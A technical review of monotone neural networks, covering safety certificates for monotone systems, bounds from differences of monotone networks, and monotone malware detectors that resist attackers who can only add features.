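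Looking further ahead can reduce the number of boxes. In a K-step certificate, the third condition applies to the next state only after B has stayed at or below δ for K consecutive states. On a motorway with two segments, Alavi and colleagues needed 103,000 boxes with K = 1 but only four with K = 100. One of the four boxes has its upper corner at densities of (40, 40), the edge of the safe region. The one-step check fails at that corner because the first density rises to 41.7, which is unsafe, but the congestion clears over 100 steps.

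A much simpler check would have worked for several of these examples. Suppose a safe state z is above every initial state, and f(z, w̄) ≤ z. Any state x ≤ z then satisfies f(x, w) ≤ f(z, w̄) ≤ z, so the system stays below z forever. On the two-segment motorway, z = (20, 20) moves to (19.8, 20), so a single simulated step proves safety. On the 1,000-segment motorway, a density of 10 in every segment works the same way.

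The oscillator example is just as easy. The controller must keep every oscillator's phase below a limit. When all the phases are equal and the control input is zero, the phases stay constant. The highest initial state has equal phases, so it can serve as z, and a controller that always applies zero input is safe. A better test would use systems for which no such z is easy to find.

The guarantee also depends on the system being monotone. Alavi and colleagues assume this from knowledge of the physics, and a finite number of queries to an unknown simulator can't prove it. If raising the current state sometimes lowers the next one, the corner checks can all succeed while a state inside a box becomes unsafe.

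### Systems with monotone parts

*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, September 2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, relaxes this assumption by requiring only the parts of a system to be monotone. If raising x₁ lowers the next value of x₂, the whole system is not monotone, but the second part is monotone in its own state and in the input −x₁. The minus sign becomes part of the connection between the two parts. This works for any system in which the effect of one variable on another never changes sign.

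Each part i has its own monotone function B_i, and the certificate for the whole system is the sum of these functions. Checks at the corners of boxes show that the next value of B_i is at most λ times its current value plus an allowance, where λ is a fixed non-negative number. The allowance depends on the part's state and on the inputs it receives from other parts. A separate condition on how the parts are connected ensures that the allowances sum to at most zero. The next total is then at most λ times the current total, so a total that is at or below zero stays there.

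Alavi and colleagues tested the method on a loop of genes in which each gene's product promotes the next gene, except the last, which represses the first. The method took 310 samples and 0.4 minutes with 5 genes, and 3,100 samples and 15 minutes with 50 genes. However, they counted a state as unsafe only if every product was above 0.8 at the same time. Proving that no single product ever exceeds 0.8 would be a stronger result, and this method would require a separate certificate for each gene to prove it.

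## Differences of monotone networks

The difference g − h of two monotone networks need not be monotone, so raising an input can lower the output. With suitable choices of g and h, the difference can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Evaluating g and h at the lowest and highest corners of an input box still gives valid bounds on g − h, but these bounds are generally no longer exact.

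### Splitting a function in two

Suppose no slope of f is ever below −λ. Then

g(x) = f(x) + λ(x₁ + … + x_d) and h(x) = λ(x₁ + … + x_d)

are both monotone, and f = g − h. Nolte and colleagues add the same linear term to make a network monotone, whereas here h takes it away again. Every ReLU, tanh or sigmoid network has bounded slopes, so every such network is a difference of two monotone functions.

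Polynomials on the unit cube are even easier to split. A product such as x₁x₂ never falls when an input rises, so we can put the terms with positive coefficients in g and those with negative coefficients, with their signs flipped, in h. For the smooth version of XOR, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, this gives g = x₁ + x₂ and h = 2x₁x₂. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna use both methods in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They approximate a smooth function with a polynomial, split the polynomial by sign, and use the linear term for the remainder.

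Subtraction removes the convexity limit as well. No non-negative ReLU network of any depth can approximate the maximum of two numbers closely, but the difference of two such networks can approximate any continuous function, even with one hidden layer each. For example,

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁² + x₂²).

On the unit square, each quantity being squared is non-negative, so each square is an increasing convex function of a single number. One layer of ReLUs with non-negative weights can approximate any such function. Longer products have similar expansions, so the method covers all polynomials, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function on the cube. *A Universal Approximation Result for Difference of log-sum-exp Neural Networks* gives a related result for networks with exponential hidden units and a logarithm at the output. Each of these networks computes a convex function, but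 differences of two such networks are universal approximators.

One can also put the minus sign at the input, by giving a monotone network both x and −x. A difference g(x) − h(x) of monotone networks is a special case, because −h(x) is a monotone function of −x. With both x and −x as inputs, no two different inputs are comparable, so every data set is monotone and Mikulincer and Reichman's four-layer threshold network can fit it. With plain ReLUs, though, the position of the minus sign matters. A non-negative ReLU network that receives x and −x still computes only convex functions, because −x is linear.

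### Class scores

A classifier with one score per class already contains a subtraction, because the predicted class depends only on the differences between scores. If an unconstrained classifier's scores have no slope below −λ, adding λ(x₁ + … + x_d) to every score makes them all monotone without changing the differences between them. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the probabilities don't change either.

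This explains Chorowski and Zurada's 2015 result that a non-negative network with a softmax output can match an unconstrained one. According to Neacșu, they wanted non-negative weights for a different reason, hoping to obtain hidden units that correspond to identifiable concepts.

Non-negative weights therefore barely restrict which classes such a network can predict, and they do not protect against an attacker who increases input values. To keep the guarantee, image classifiers need a separate one-against-all output for each class.

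### Monotone features

An encoder turns each input into a list of features, so inputs with nearby features can be treated as similar. Krasnov and colleagues proved a limit on how many extra features an encoder needs if every feature must be monotone. Suppose an encoder has N features, k of which both rise and fall, and it maps each point of a finite data set into one of several disjoint balls. Then a monotone encoder with N + k features, which is at most 2N, can sort the points into the same groups, using disjoint ellipsoids instead of balls.

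The construction splits each of the k features into a difference g − h and uses g and h as two separate features. It also reverses the sign of any feature that only decreases.

The theorem preserves the grouping of the data points but not the distances between them. For example, the feature f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. It is the difference of min(x, 1) and max(x − 1, 0). The original feature is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, but the new features are (0, 0) at x = 0 and (1, 1) at x = 2.

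The pairs (g, h) whose difference is close to a given value fill an infinitely long strip. A finite data set covers only part of the strip, so a long enough ellipsoid inside the strip can contain all the relevant points. A new input might lie in the right strip but outside the ellipsoid, so the theorem does not guarantee that new inputs will be grouped correctly.

The theorem always holds with N + 1 monotone features, rather than 2N. Adding λ(x₁ + … + x_d) to every feature makes them all monotone, and one extra feature equal to this term allows it to be subtracted again, so the rest of the proof still works. The extra feature is sometimes necessary, as in the example above. A single monotone feature's value at 1 must lie between its values at 0 and 2 (or equal one of them), so any interval containing the values at 0 and 2 also contains the value at 1.

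Krasnov and colleagues tested the doubling rule on four datasets by classifying each input according to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space. On handwritten digits and measurements of beans, the monotone encoder did worse than an unconstrained one when both had the same number of features, but better when it had twice as many. On telescope data, the monotone encoder did better even with the same number. On images of clothing, they gave the 32-feature monotone encoder more flexible curves than the other encoders so that it would beat the 16-feature unconstrained one.

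These results give some support to doubling as a rule of thumb. They don't test the theorem, because nearest neighbours depend on distances, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that distances are preserved.

### Bounds from two opposite corners

A function f is mixed-monotone if it has a decomposition function d(x, y) that never falls as x rises, never rises as y rises, and equals f(x) when y = x. If f = g − h, where g and h are monotone, then d(x, y) = g(x) − h(y) meets these conditions. If f(x) = N(x, −x), where N is a monotone network, then d(x, y) = N(x, −y) also meets them.

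Now let x lie in a box with lower corner l and upper corner u. Changing d(x, x) to d(l, u) lowers the first argument and raises the second, and neither change can raise d. Changing it to d(u, l) does the opposite. Therefore

d(l, u) ≤ f(x) ≤ d(u, l).

For a difference g − h, the lower bound is g(l) − h(u) and the upper bound is g(u) − h(l). Computing both bounds only requires evaluating g and h at l and u.

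The bounds are usually not exact, because they combine g at one corner with h at the other. How wide they are depends on the decomposition. For f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], the true range is 0 to 1, and *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* compares two decompositions:

| g(x) | h(x) | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | −2 to 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | −1 to 1 |

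Adding the same increasing function to g and h leaves f unchanged but widens the bounds. Splitting f with the linear term λx gives bounds of −2λ to 2λ. The smallest λ that works is 1, which gives −2 to 2, while λ = 10 gives −20 to 20.

The same problem affects class scores. In the earlier example, the score x + 1 always leads the score x by 1, but the corner bounds on that lead are −2 and 4 because both scores contain x.

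### The narrowest possible bounds

Jonas Fingerhut, Lukas Koller and Matthias Althoff, whose October 2026 paper contains these two decompositions, also proved how narrow the bounds can be. For a chain of inputs in the box, l ≤ x₀ ≤ x₁ ≤ … ≤ x_p ≤ u, the total variation of f along the chain is the sum of the absolute changes in f between consecutive inputs.

At each step, f changes by at most the rise in g plus the rise in h. Adding up the steps shows that the total variation is at most

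[g(u) − g(l)] + [h(u) − h(l)],

which is exactly the width of the bounds. No decomposition into a difference of monotone functions can therefore give bounds narrower than the largest total variation along any chain. In the example, f rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so the minimum width is 2, and the bounds from −1 to 1 are the narrowest possible.

Some decomposition always reaches this minimum. Let V(x) be the largest total variation along any chain from l to x, and let

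g = (V + f)/2 and h = (V − f)/2.

Then g − h = f. Any chain ending at x can be extended to x′, so when the input rises from x to x′, V rises by at least |f(x′) − f(x)|, and so neither g nor h can fall. The width of the bounds is V(u) − V(l), which is the minimum because V(l) = 0. In the example, V(x) = x, and the formulas give min(x, 1) and max(x − 1, 0).

With one input, the same decomposition is also the best possible on every smaller interval, but with several inputs this can fail. On the unit square, the smooth version of XOR rises by 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and falls by 1 from there to (1, 1), so the bounds on the whole square must be at least 2 wide. The function only rises on the small square from (0, 0) to (½, ½) and only falls on the one from (½, ½) to (1, 1), with a total variation of ½ on each. The widths of any decomposition's bounds on these two small squares add up to its width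 on the whole square, so on at least one of them the bounds are at least 1 wide, twice the necessary width.

The minimum applies only to differences, and other decomposition functions can give tighter bounds. With one input, let d(x, y) be the lowest value of f between x and y when x ≤ y, and the highest value when x ≥ y. This gives the exact range, but computing d requires finding the extremes of f, which the corner method was meant to avoid.

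### Training for tight bounds

Fingerhut and colleagues train g and h together as two non-negative networks and use the width of the bounds as part of the training objective. Each network has 32 neurons per hidden layer, divided among Runje and Shankaranarayana's types of activation: ReLU, reflected ReLU and a bounded function, here tanh. A model with several outputs has a separate pair of networks for each. The loss for an input x with target t is

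(f(x) − t)² + β × (width of the bounds on a box around x).

Computing this loss takes one evaluation for the error and two for the bounds, so a training step needs only a few times the usual computation. Other methods that penalise wide bounds must pass a set through every layer at each step. Fingerhut and colleagues raise β from zero in stages during training so that the network fits the data before its bounds tighten.

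The weights were kept non-negative by taking absolute values, and the initial weights were scaled so that sums wouldn't grow with the width of the layers. With initial weights about 3.6 times as large, the network failed to fit a simple curve. When negative weights were instead reset to zero every 30 epochs (passes through the data), about a third of the weights ended at zero, and R², the share of the output's variance that the network explained, fell from 0.98 to 0.76.

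Their main test function was sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x for x between −3 and 3. They compared the corner bounds with those from zonotopes, CROWN and α-CROWN on the same trained networks. Zonotopes are symmetric shapes that record linear dependencies between neurons. CROWN puts one straight line above each activation and one below it, and α-CROWN also adjusts these lines to tighten the bounds. The table shows the width of each method's bounds divided by the range of sampled outputs, so 1 is ideal. These results are for networks with no width penalty and an input that could vary by 0.05 in either direction.

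| Layers | Corners | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |
| Relative time, 8 layers | 1 | 32 | 256 | 20,600 |

With two layers, the corner bounds were more than three times as wide as the alternatives. With eight layers, they were tighter than the bounds from zonotopes and CROWN, and 5.1% wider than those from α-CROWN. They took 0.21 milliseconds to compute, compared with 54 milliseconds for CROWN and 4.3 seconds for α-CROWN.

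Interval bound propagation gives the same bounds as evaluating the networks at the corners, because both networks have non-negative weights. It took about ten times as long, but Fingerhut and colleagues did not separate the method's own computation time from software overhead. Interval propagation normally needs about as much computation as four network evaluations, so much of the difference is probably overhead. The architecture therefore helps mainly by making the bounds from interval propagation, which takes little computation but is usually loose, much tighter.

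The width penalty tightened the bounds further. The next table is for three-layer networks. The tanks task is to predict the water levels in two connected tanks.

| β | Test function: relative width | Test function: R² | Tanks: relative width | Tanks: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.821 | 0.985 | 1.883 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 1.024 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 1.004 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
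| 1 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.865 |

A small penalty made the bounds almost exact without lowering accuracy on the test function. Once they are exact, a larger penalty can narrow them only by making the function flatter, which lowers accuracy.

Bounds this close to the true range are possible only because the boxes are small. In most small boxes the function only rises or only falls, so its total variation equals its range. Over the whole interval from −3 to 3, the test function has a range of about 2.07 but a total variation of about 4.05. Any difference of monotone functions that represents it exactly would therefore give bounds almost twice as wide as the true range.

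Without the penalty, R² was at most 0.011 lower than for unconstrained networks on any task. The unconstrained networks were already almost perfect, so even this small a drop could multiply the unexplained variance. With four layers on the test function, unexplained variance rose about 50-fold, from 0.02% to 1.05%. With eight layers on the tanks task, the two kinds of network were equally accurate.

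Fingerhut and colleagues also tried building g and h with the method of Nolte and colleagues. The linear terms this method adds cancel in the output but still widen the bounds. On a task with two inputs, the bounds were 19.4 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.045 times for non-negative networks. With eight layers, the networks built with Nolte's method also fitted the test function much worse, with an R² of 0.75.

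When the number of inputs rose from 2 to 100, the relative width of the corner bounds grew from 1.05 to 1.17, while that of zonotope bounds on an unconstrained network grew from 1.65 to 360. The 360 is weak evidence, because some of the unconstrained networks with 100 inputs had an R² below 0.9. Fingerhut and colleagues say they don't use such cases for comparisons, but they cite this one in their main results. The task was also fairly easy, since only two of the inputs had a nonlinear effect.

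They also applied a network repeatedly to predict the tanks' states over many time steps, using each step's bounds as the next step's input box. The corner bounds stayed close to the sampled states, while the zonotope bounds on an eight-layer unconstrained network grew without limit. However, the tanks are a monotone system with a constant inflow, so two simulations would bound their states anyway. All the experiments were regression tasks. The bounds apply to the network's predictions, not to the real system.

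Fingerhut and colleagues believed that nobody had previously used enforced monotonicity for formal verification, but Gauffriau and colleagues had done so in 2021.

### Decomposing a trained network

One can decompose an existing network using bounds on its Jacobian. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) starts with a lower and an upper bound on each partial derivative over the input box. If the midpoint of the two bounds is non-negative, the method treats the output as increasing in that input, and otherwise as decreasing. It then evaluates the network at two opposite corners of the box, one with every input at its supposedly worst value and one with every input at its supposedly best value.

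If a slope might have either sign, the corners alone aren't enough to bound the output, so Meyer adds a correction. For example, if he treats the output as rising in an input whose slope could be as low as −0.2, and the box is 0.5 wide in that direction, he lowers the lower bound and raises the upper bound by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is the linear-term method applied only to the inputs that need a correction, each with the smallest λ that its slope bounds allow.

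Meyer's method gives the exact range when the sign of every slope is known. The earlier two-layer network with output weights [2, −1] has slopes of −1 and 4 throughout the box from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5), so the method evaluates it at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) and gives the true range, 0.5 to 5.5. Splitting the network into a positive part 2h₁ and a negative part h₂ gives a looser range of −1.5 to 7.5, the same as interval propagation. Meyer's method is also loose for 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], where the slope changes sign, and gives −2 to 2.

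Meyer bounds the Jacobian by finding the range of each activation's slope and multiplying the layers' Jacobians with interval arithmetic. Over many layers, these bounds can become very wide. Bounding one layer at a time gives tighter slope ranges but ignores how the neurons depend on the same inputs. Since it is hard to predict which approach will work better, he applies the method to every run of consecutive layers and keeps the tightest bounds. A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such runs, which is 36 for eight layers.

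The method works for any activation with bounded slopes, including GELU and SiLU, which many verification tools can't handle because these functions are not monotone. To add a new activation, a user usually needs to supply only the function, its derivative, and the points where the derivative is lowest and highest.

Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, extended the mixed monotonicity method to networks whose weights and biases are known only to lie within some range. He reports that a competing method, which tracks each neuron as a linear function of the inputs plus an error, often does better when only the inputs are uncertain. When the weights and biases are uncertain too, mixed monotonicity gave tighter bounds and used less time and memory.

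Meyer's method needs no special architecture or retraining, but the trained network determines how tight its bounds can be. Fingerhut and colleagues' method allows training for tight bounds but requires choosing the architecture in advance.

### Paired weights

Neacșu's ABBA networks carry both a set of values and their negatives through every hidden layer. The name comes from the arrangement of each layer's weights,

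[[A, B], [B, A]],

where A and B are matrices with no negative entries. If the layer receives v and −v, the top half computes Av − Bv = (A − B)v, and the bottom half computes its negative. Any matrix W can be written as A − B by putting its positive entries in A and the sizes of its negative entries in B. For W = [2, −1], these are A = [2, 0] and B = [0, 1].

The activation has to preserve the pairing. Tanh does this if the two halves have opposite biases, because it is odd. If the top half uses ReLUs, the bottom half needs reflected ReLUs. Only the first and last layers need negative weights, the first to create −x and the last to combine the two halves.

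Neacșu shows that any ordinary feed-forward network can be rewritten as an ABBA network, so ABBA networks are universal approximators. The full matrix has four times as many entries as W, but A and B each appear twice, so a layer has only twice as many weights to train. She notes that the extra parameters could still be an obstacle for deep networks.

For fully connected networks, Neacșu bounds the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the norm of the first layer, the norm of the last layer, and the norm of the product of the matrices A + B from the layers between them. If A and B come from rewriting an ordinary network, A + B contains the absolute values of its weights, and the bound equals the one Combettes and Pesquet get by replacing every weight with its absolute value. Rewriting a network therefore doesn't make it more robust or improve this bound. The benefit comes from limiting the bound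 during training, as in her gesture-recognition networks. For convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, she uses a simpler bound with a separate norm for each layer.

She compared ABBA networks with fully non-negative and ordinary networks on four image datasets. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Network | ABBA | Non-negative | Ordinary |
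|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Fully connected | 98.33% | 94.95% | 98.35% |
| MNIST (digits) | Convolutional | 98.70% | 93.27% | 98.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | 90.02% | 84.56% | 90.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 90.17% | 83.09% | 90.20% |
| Rock-paper-scissors (hands) | Convolutional | 99.08% | 67.30% | 98.86% |
| CelebA (faces, two classes) | Convolutional | 90.21% | 61.04% | 90.17% |

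ABBA networks matched the ordinary ones on every dataset, while the non-negative networks were 3 to 32 percentage points worse. On the two ten-class datasets, limited expressive power probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because non-negative networks with one score per class can in principle match unconstrained ones. Part of the gap may arise because non-negative weights are hard to train.

To test robustness, Neacșu trained ABBA networks with different Lipschitz limits and attacked them. She compared them with two defences that train on attacked images, adversarial training and TRADES, and with Deel-Lip, another method that limits the Lipschitz constant. Her claims vary in strength. She writes in one place that ABBA networks outperform state-of-the-art defences against attackers who know the whole network, and in another that they are competitive with robust networks whose weights can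 have any sign. Pesquet repeats the stronger claim in *ABBA Neural Networks*. A summary of the project, *ABBA neural networks*, claims only that ABBA networks outperform standard adversarial training when the perturbations are large.

Any robustness these networks have comes from the limit on the Lipschitz constant, not from monotonicity. The complete network subtracts one monotone network from another, so increasing a pixel's value can raise or lower a class score.

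## Monotone classifiers against an attacker who can only add

A single monotone score, unlike the difference of two monotone scores, protects against an attacker who can raise the inputs but not lower them. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) calls this attacker the "additive only" adversary. The usual example is a malware author. A detector turns each program into a list of features, such as the library functions it imports and the files it opens, and computes a score from them. The malware author can easily add an import the program never uses, but removing one it needs may break the malware.

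### The argument

Let x be the features of a malicious program before the attack and y its features afterwards. The detector flags a program when its score f is at least t.

1. The attacker's changes can only raise features, so x ≤ y.
2. The score is monotone, so f(x) ≤ f(y).
3. The detector flagged the original program, so f(x) ≥ t.

Therefore f(y) ≥ t, and the detector also flags the altered program. This holds however much the attacker adds, even if they know every weight in the network.

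Suppose that encrypting a user's files adds 4 to a detector's score, each of ten features common in ordinary software subtracts 0.5, and the detection threshold t is 3. An attacker who adds three of these features lowers the score from 4 to 2.5 and evades detection. In a monotone detector, these features can't have negative weights. If their weights are zero, the score stays at 4.

The drawback is that harmless features can no longer count as evidence that a program is benign. If a benign program has every feature of a piece of malware, a monotone detector that flags the malware must flag the benign program too. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that this problem affects 32% of the malware in its Android data when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% when it uses every feature.

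The argument also doesn't cover malware that the detector missed before the attacker modified it. A detector that never flags anything is perfectly robust in this sense, so robustness figures mean little without detection rates.

### Small changes in any direction

Most research on adversarial examples studies whether a classifier's decision on a particular input stays the same under every change up to some small size. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, call this local robustness. Monotonicity is a global property because it covers every pair of comparable inputs, including inputs unlike the training data. That coverage matters for malware, which changes constantly. But monotonicity doesn't imply local robustness, as we saw with the function 1000x.

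An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), shows how large the difference can be. It represented each PDF file by the paths in its tree of objects and compared an ordinary neural network with monotone boosted decision trees. The table shows the share of malicious test files that each model provably still flags.

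| Attacker's power | Ordinary network | Best monotone model |
|---|---|---|
| Insert anything anywhere | 0% | 99.06% |
| Delete anything in one main branch | 90.25% | 8.78% |
| Delete anything in two main branches | 49.82% | 0% |

To a monotone detector, an emptier file is never more suspicious, so deletion is the natural attack.

Many of these deletions would also destroy the malware. An optimiser found feature changes that evaded the monotone models, but none of the files rebuilt with those changes was still malicious. Another attack kept the malicious behaviour while removing features that revealed it, by moving the malicious code elsewhere in the document and deleting other objects. This attack evaded a monotone model on every file, with at most ten feature changes.

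### Features that fall when content is added

The first premise concerns features, and adding content to a program can lower some of them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a histogram of each character's share of a program's readable text. If a suspicious character makes up 30 of 100 characters, adding 200 other characters lowers its share from 30% to 10%. Using the character's count instead of its share solves the problem.

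Padding can cause the same problem. Fleshman and colleagues' network was trained on files padded to a fixed length, and it learned weights under which padding slightly raised a file's malware score. A few files therefore evaded detection when added content replaced padding.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) went through a detector's features category by category and assessed whether an attacker could easily switch each feature on, off, both or neither. They dropped features that attackers could switch both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept at least part of 8 of the 13 categories. They replaced counts with yes-or-no features such as "opened at least 32 files". But the names of some features in their trained model, such as one ending in "2_4", suggest ranges. A range feature would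 not be monotone, because it would switch off once the count passed the upper limit.

If attackers can easily switch a feature off but not on, the classifier's designer can reverse it. Incer and colleagues used a feature that is 1 unless a particular trusted company has digitally signed the program, since malware authors can remove a signature but can't easily obtain one. They accepted only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. This caution was sensible because, according to Microsoft, attackers have impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates. The monotone models in Microsoft's antivirus software ignore certificates altogether.

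The second premise has to hold for the whole network. It is not enough for the last layer to have non-negative weights and receive non-negative inputs, although Fleshman and colleagues write that it is. If a hidden unit computes h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and the output is 3h, both conditions hold, yet raising x₂ from 0 to 1 when x₁ = 1 lowers the output from 6 to 3. Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer of their own malware detector. Herzog and colleagues tested a detector in which only the output layer had non-negative weights, and their strongest attack evaded it every time. *Mal2GCN* (2021) found that a detector made of two networks resisted added code only when both had non-negative weights.

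Herzog and colleagues keep most of the weights unrestricted. Their detector passes each feature separately through an ordinary network, which turns it into a list of 200 numbers. It then takes the largest value in each position across all the program's features, and a final layer with non-negative weights computes the score. Adding a feature can't lower any of these maxima, so it can't lower the score.

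### Substitution and hiding

An attacker can also replace one item with an equivalent one, which lowers one feature and raises another. For instance, a program can load a library while running instead of listing it in advance. Incer and colleagues therefore used a single feature for both ways of importing a library. Switching packers, which are tools that hide a program's contents, would also turn one feature off and another on, so they recorded only whether the program used any packer.

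An attacker who starts using a packer is harder to deal with, because packing can hide many other features at once. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing out of their threat model and suggest running the program in a controlled environment, where its behaviour may reveal what the file conceals. Their guarantee would then depend on whether the attacker can suppress the behavioural features.

A detector can still use features that attackers can change in both directions if it limits how much each one affects the score. Chen, Liao and colleagues require that no change to such a feature moves the score by more than a constant c. If a program's score is at least t + c, changing that feature alone cannot get it past the detector. They trained a set of logical rules to detect Twitter spam accounts while satisfying five global properties. The rule set's true positive rate (the share of spam accounts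 it caught) was 5.4% lower than an unconstrained model's, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher.

### Attackers who want false alarms

*From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) describes attackers who want harmless data flagged, whereas Fleshman et al. and Incer et al. assume that attackers have little reason to get harmless programs flagged. By planting a known malware pattern in harmless data, these attackers can make a virus scanner block or delete that data, for example to destroy a user's emails. A scanner that flags every file containing a known pattern is monotone, because adding content never removes the pattern.

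In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) altered benign Windows programs to make detectors flag them, and found this about as effective as disguising malware. The altered programs did more damage than disguised malware when they were included in a detector's training data. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity does not prevent this kind of poisoning.

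If attackers can add any feature, no useful detector can resist both evasion and false alarms. Suppose a detector flags program A but not program B, and let program C have all the features of both. An attacker can turn A into C by adding features, so the detector must flag C to resist evasion. But adding features to B also produces C, so flagging C allows a false alarm. A designer therefore has to choose which error to prevent, and a monotone malware detector prevents evasion.

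### Attacks as an order on programs

Gimenez and colleagues state the additive argument for programs instead of feature vectors. They write P ≤_M P′ if some sequence of transformations from M, the set available to the attacker, turns program P into program P′. Many pairs of programs are not comparable, as in the componentwise order. But two different programs can each be below the other, which the componentwise order does not allow. This happens, for example, when the attacker can replace either of two equivalent function calls with the other.

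Let φ(P) be the features of P. A detector is robust against M if, whenever P ≤_M P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ t, also f(φ(P′)) ≥ t. Two conditions are sufficient for this:

- P ≤_M P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), so the attacker can't lower any feature.
- f is monotone.

If the attacker can turn P into P′ and back, the first condition requires the two programs to have identical features. This is why Incer and colleagues had to merge equivalent features.

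Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be written as a monotone function of suitably processed features. They therefore conclude that monotone detectors are more than one defence among many.

The theorem is weaker than this suggests, because any detector, robust or not, can be written in this form. Its score can serve as the processed feature, and the remaining function is then the identity, which is monotone. The theorem bears on robustness only if the attacker also cannot lower the processed feature. The proof assumes that a robust detector's score has this property, but the definition of robustness allows the score to fall from 0.9 to 0.8 when t = 0.5.

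The detector's final decision, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, does have the property, because robustness means that the attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0. The converse is therefore true for decisions, but it only restates the definition of robustness. It doesn't help anyone find a robust detector, because the processing step already contains the whole detector.

A more informative converse would use features chosen in advance that work for every robust detector. This is possible if φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) *exactly* when the attacker can turn P into P′. For example, this condition holds when each feature records whether one item from a fixed list is present, and the attacker can add any combination of those items but do nothing else. Every robust detector that uses these features must then make monotone decisions, so any accuracy lost by requiring monotone decisions would also be lost by requiring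 robustness alone.

Such features are harder to find when the list of possible items is open-ended. *Monotone and Separable Set Functions* (2025) studies functions F that represent a set of items by a fixed number of coordinates. If the items are points in an open region of space and the sets can be any finite size, no continuous F can guarantee that F(S) ≤ F(T) only when T contains S.

### Two feature sets and eight attacks

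Gimenez and colleagues tested their theory on 67,000 Windows malware samples from 670 families and 16,611 benign programs. They trained each detector on 12,000 malware samples and 12,000 benign ones, and compared two sets of features. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features, including histograms. The other set has 40 features, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports. The researchers picked these by hand because an attacker without the malware's source code can't easily lower them.

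They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught, allowing 60 seconds per attack. The attacks changed the files without changing what the programs did. In the table, robustness is the share of these 200 programs that the detector still caught after every attack. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing gives 50%.

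| Detector | Hand-picked: AUC | Hand-picked: robustness | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

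On the EMBER features, the monotone network was less robust than the plain one by 21 programs out of 200, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. Monotonicity gives no guarantee here because the attacks can lower some features, which can lower a monotone score. For boosted trees, the constraint made almost no difference to robustness.

No attack evaded either network on the hand-picked features. The theory predicts this for the monotone network, but the plain network's AUC was about 21 points higher. This experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing features carefully, but it gives little reason to add a monotonicity constraint. The constraint would still protect against untried attacks, provided they can't lower the features. For the plain network, finding no evasions among 200 programs is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%, and a stronger attack might succeed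 more often.

Program size is probably the reason for the monotone network's low AUC. Several of the hand-picked features tend to grow with program size, so a large benign program can match or exceed a small malicious one in all 40 features. A monotone detector must then give the benign program at least as high a score. With thousands of features, it is less common for one program to match or exceed another in every feature, which may be why the constraint lowered AUC by only about 4 points on EMBER.

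Gimenez and colleagues thought the random forest offered the best compromise on the hand-picked features, although it has no guarantee.

### Learning which features to combine

Choosing features by hand takes expertise, so Gimenez and colleagues also designed ERDALT ("Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation"), a network that learns from examples of attacks. Its first layer multiplies the features by a matrix L, with no bias or activation, and a monotone network computes the score from the result.

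Each transformation changes the feature vector by a vector δ. Suppose two features count calls to the equivalent functions CreateFile and CreateFileEx. Replacing a call to the first with a call to the second gives δ = (−1, 1). Training penalises L whenever Lδ has a negative entry for a known δ.

If Lδ has no negative entries for any feature change δ the attacker can produce, the detector is robust. A sequence of transformations changes the features by δ₁ + … + δₙ. Because L is linear, the first layer's output changes by Lδ₁ + … + Lδₙ, which also has no negative entries, so the monotone network's score can't fall.

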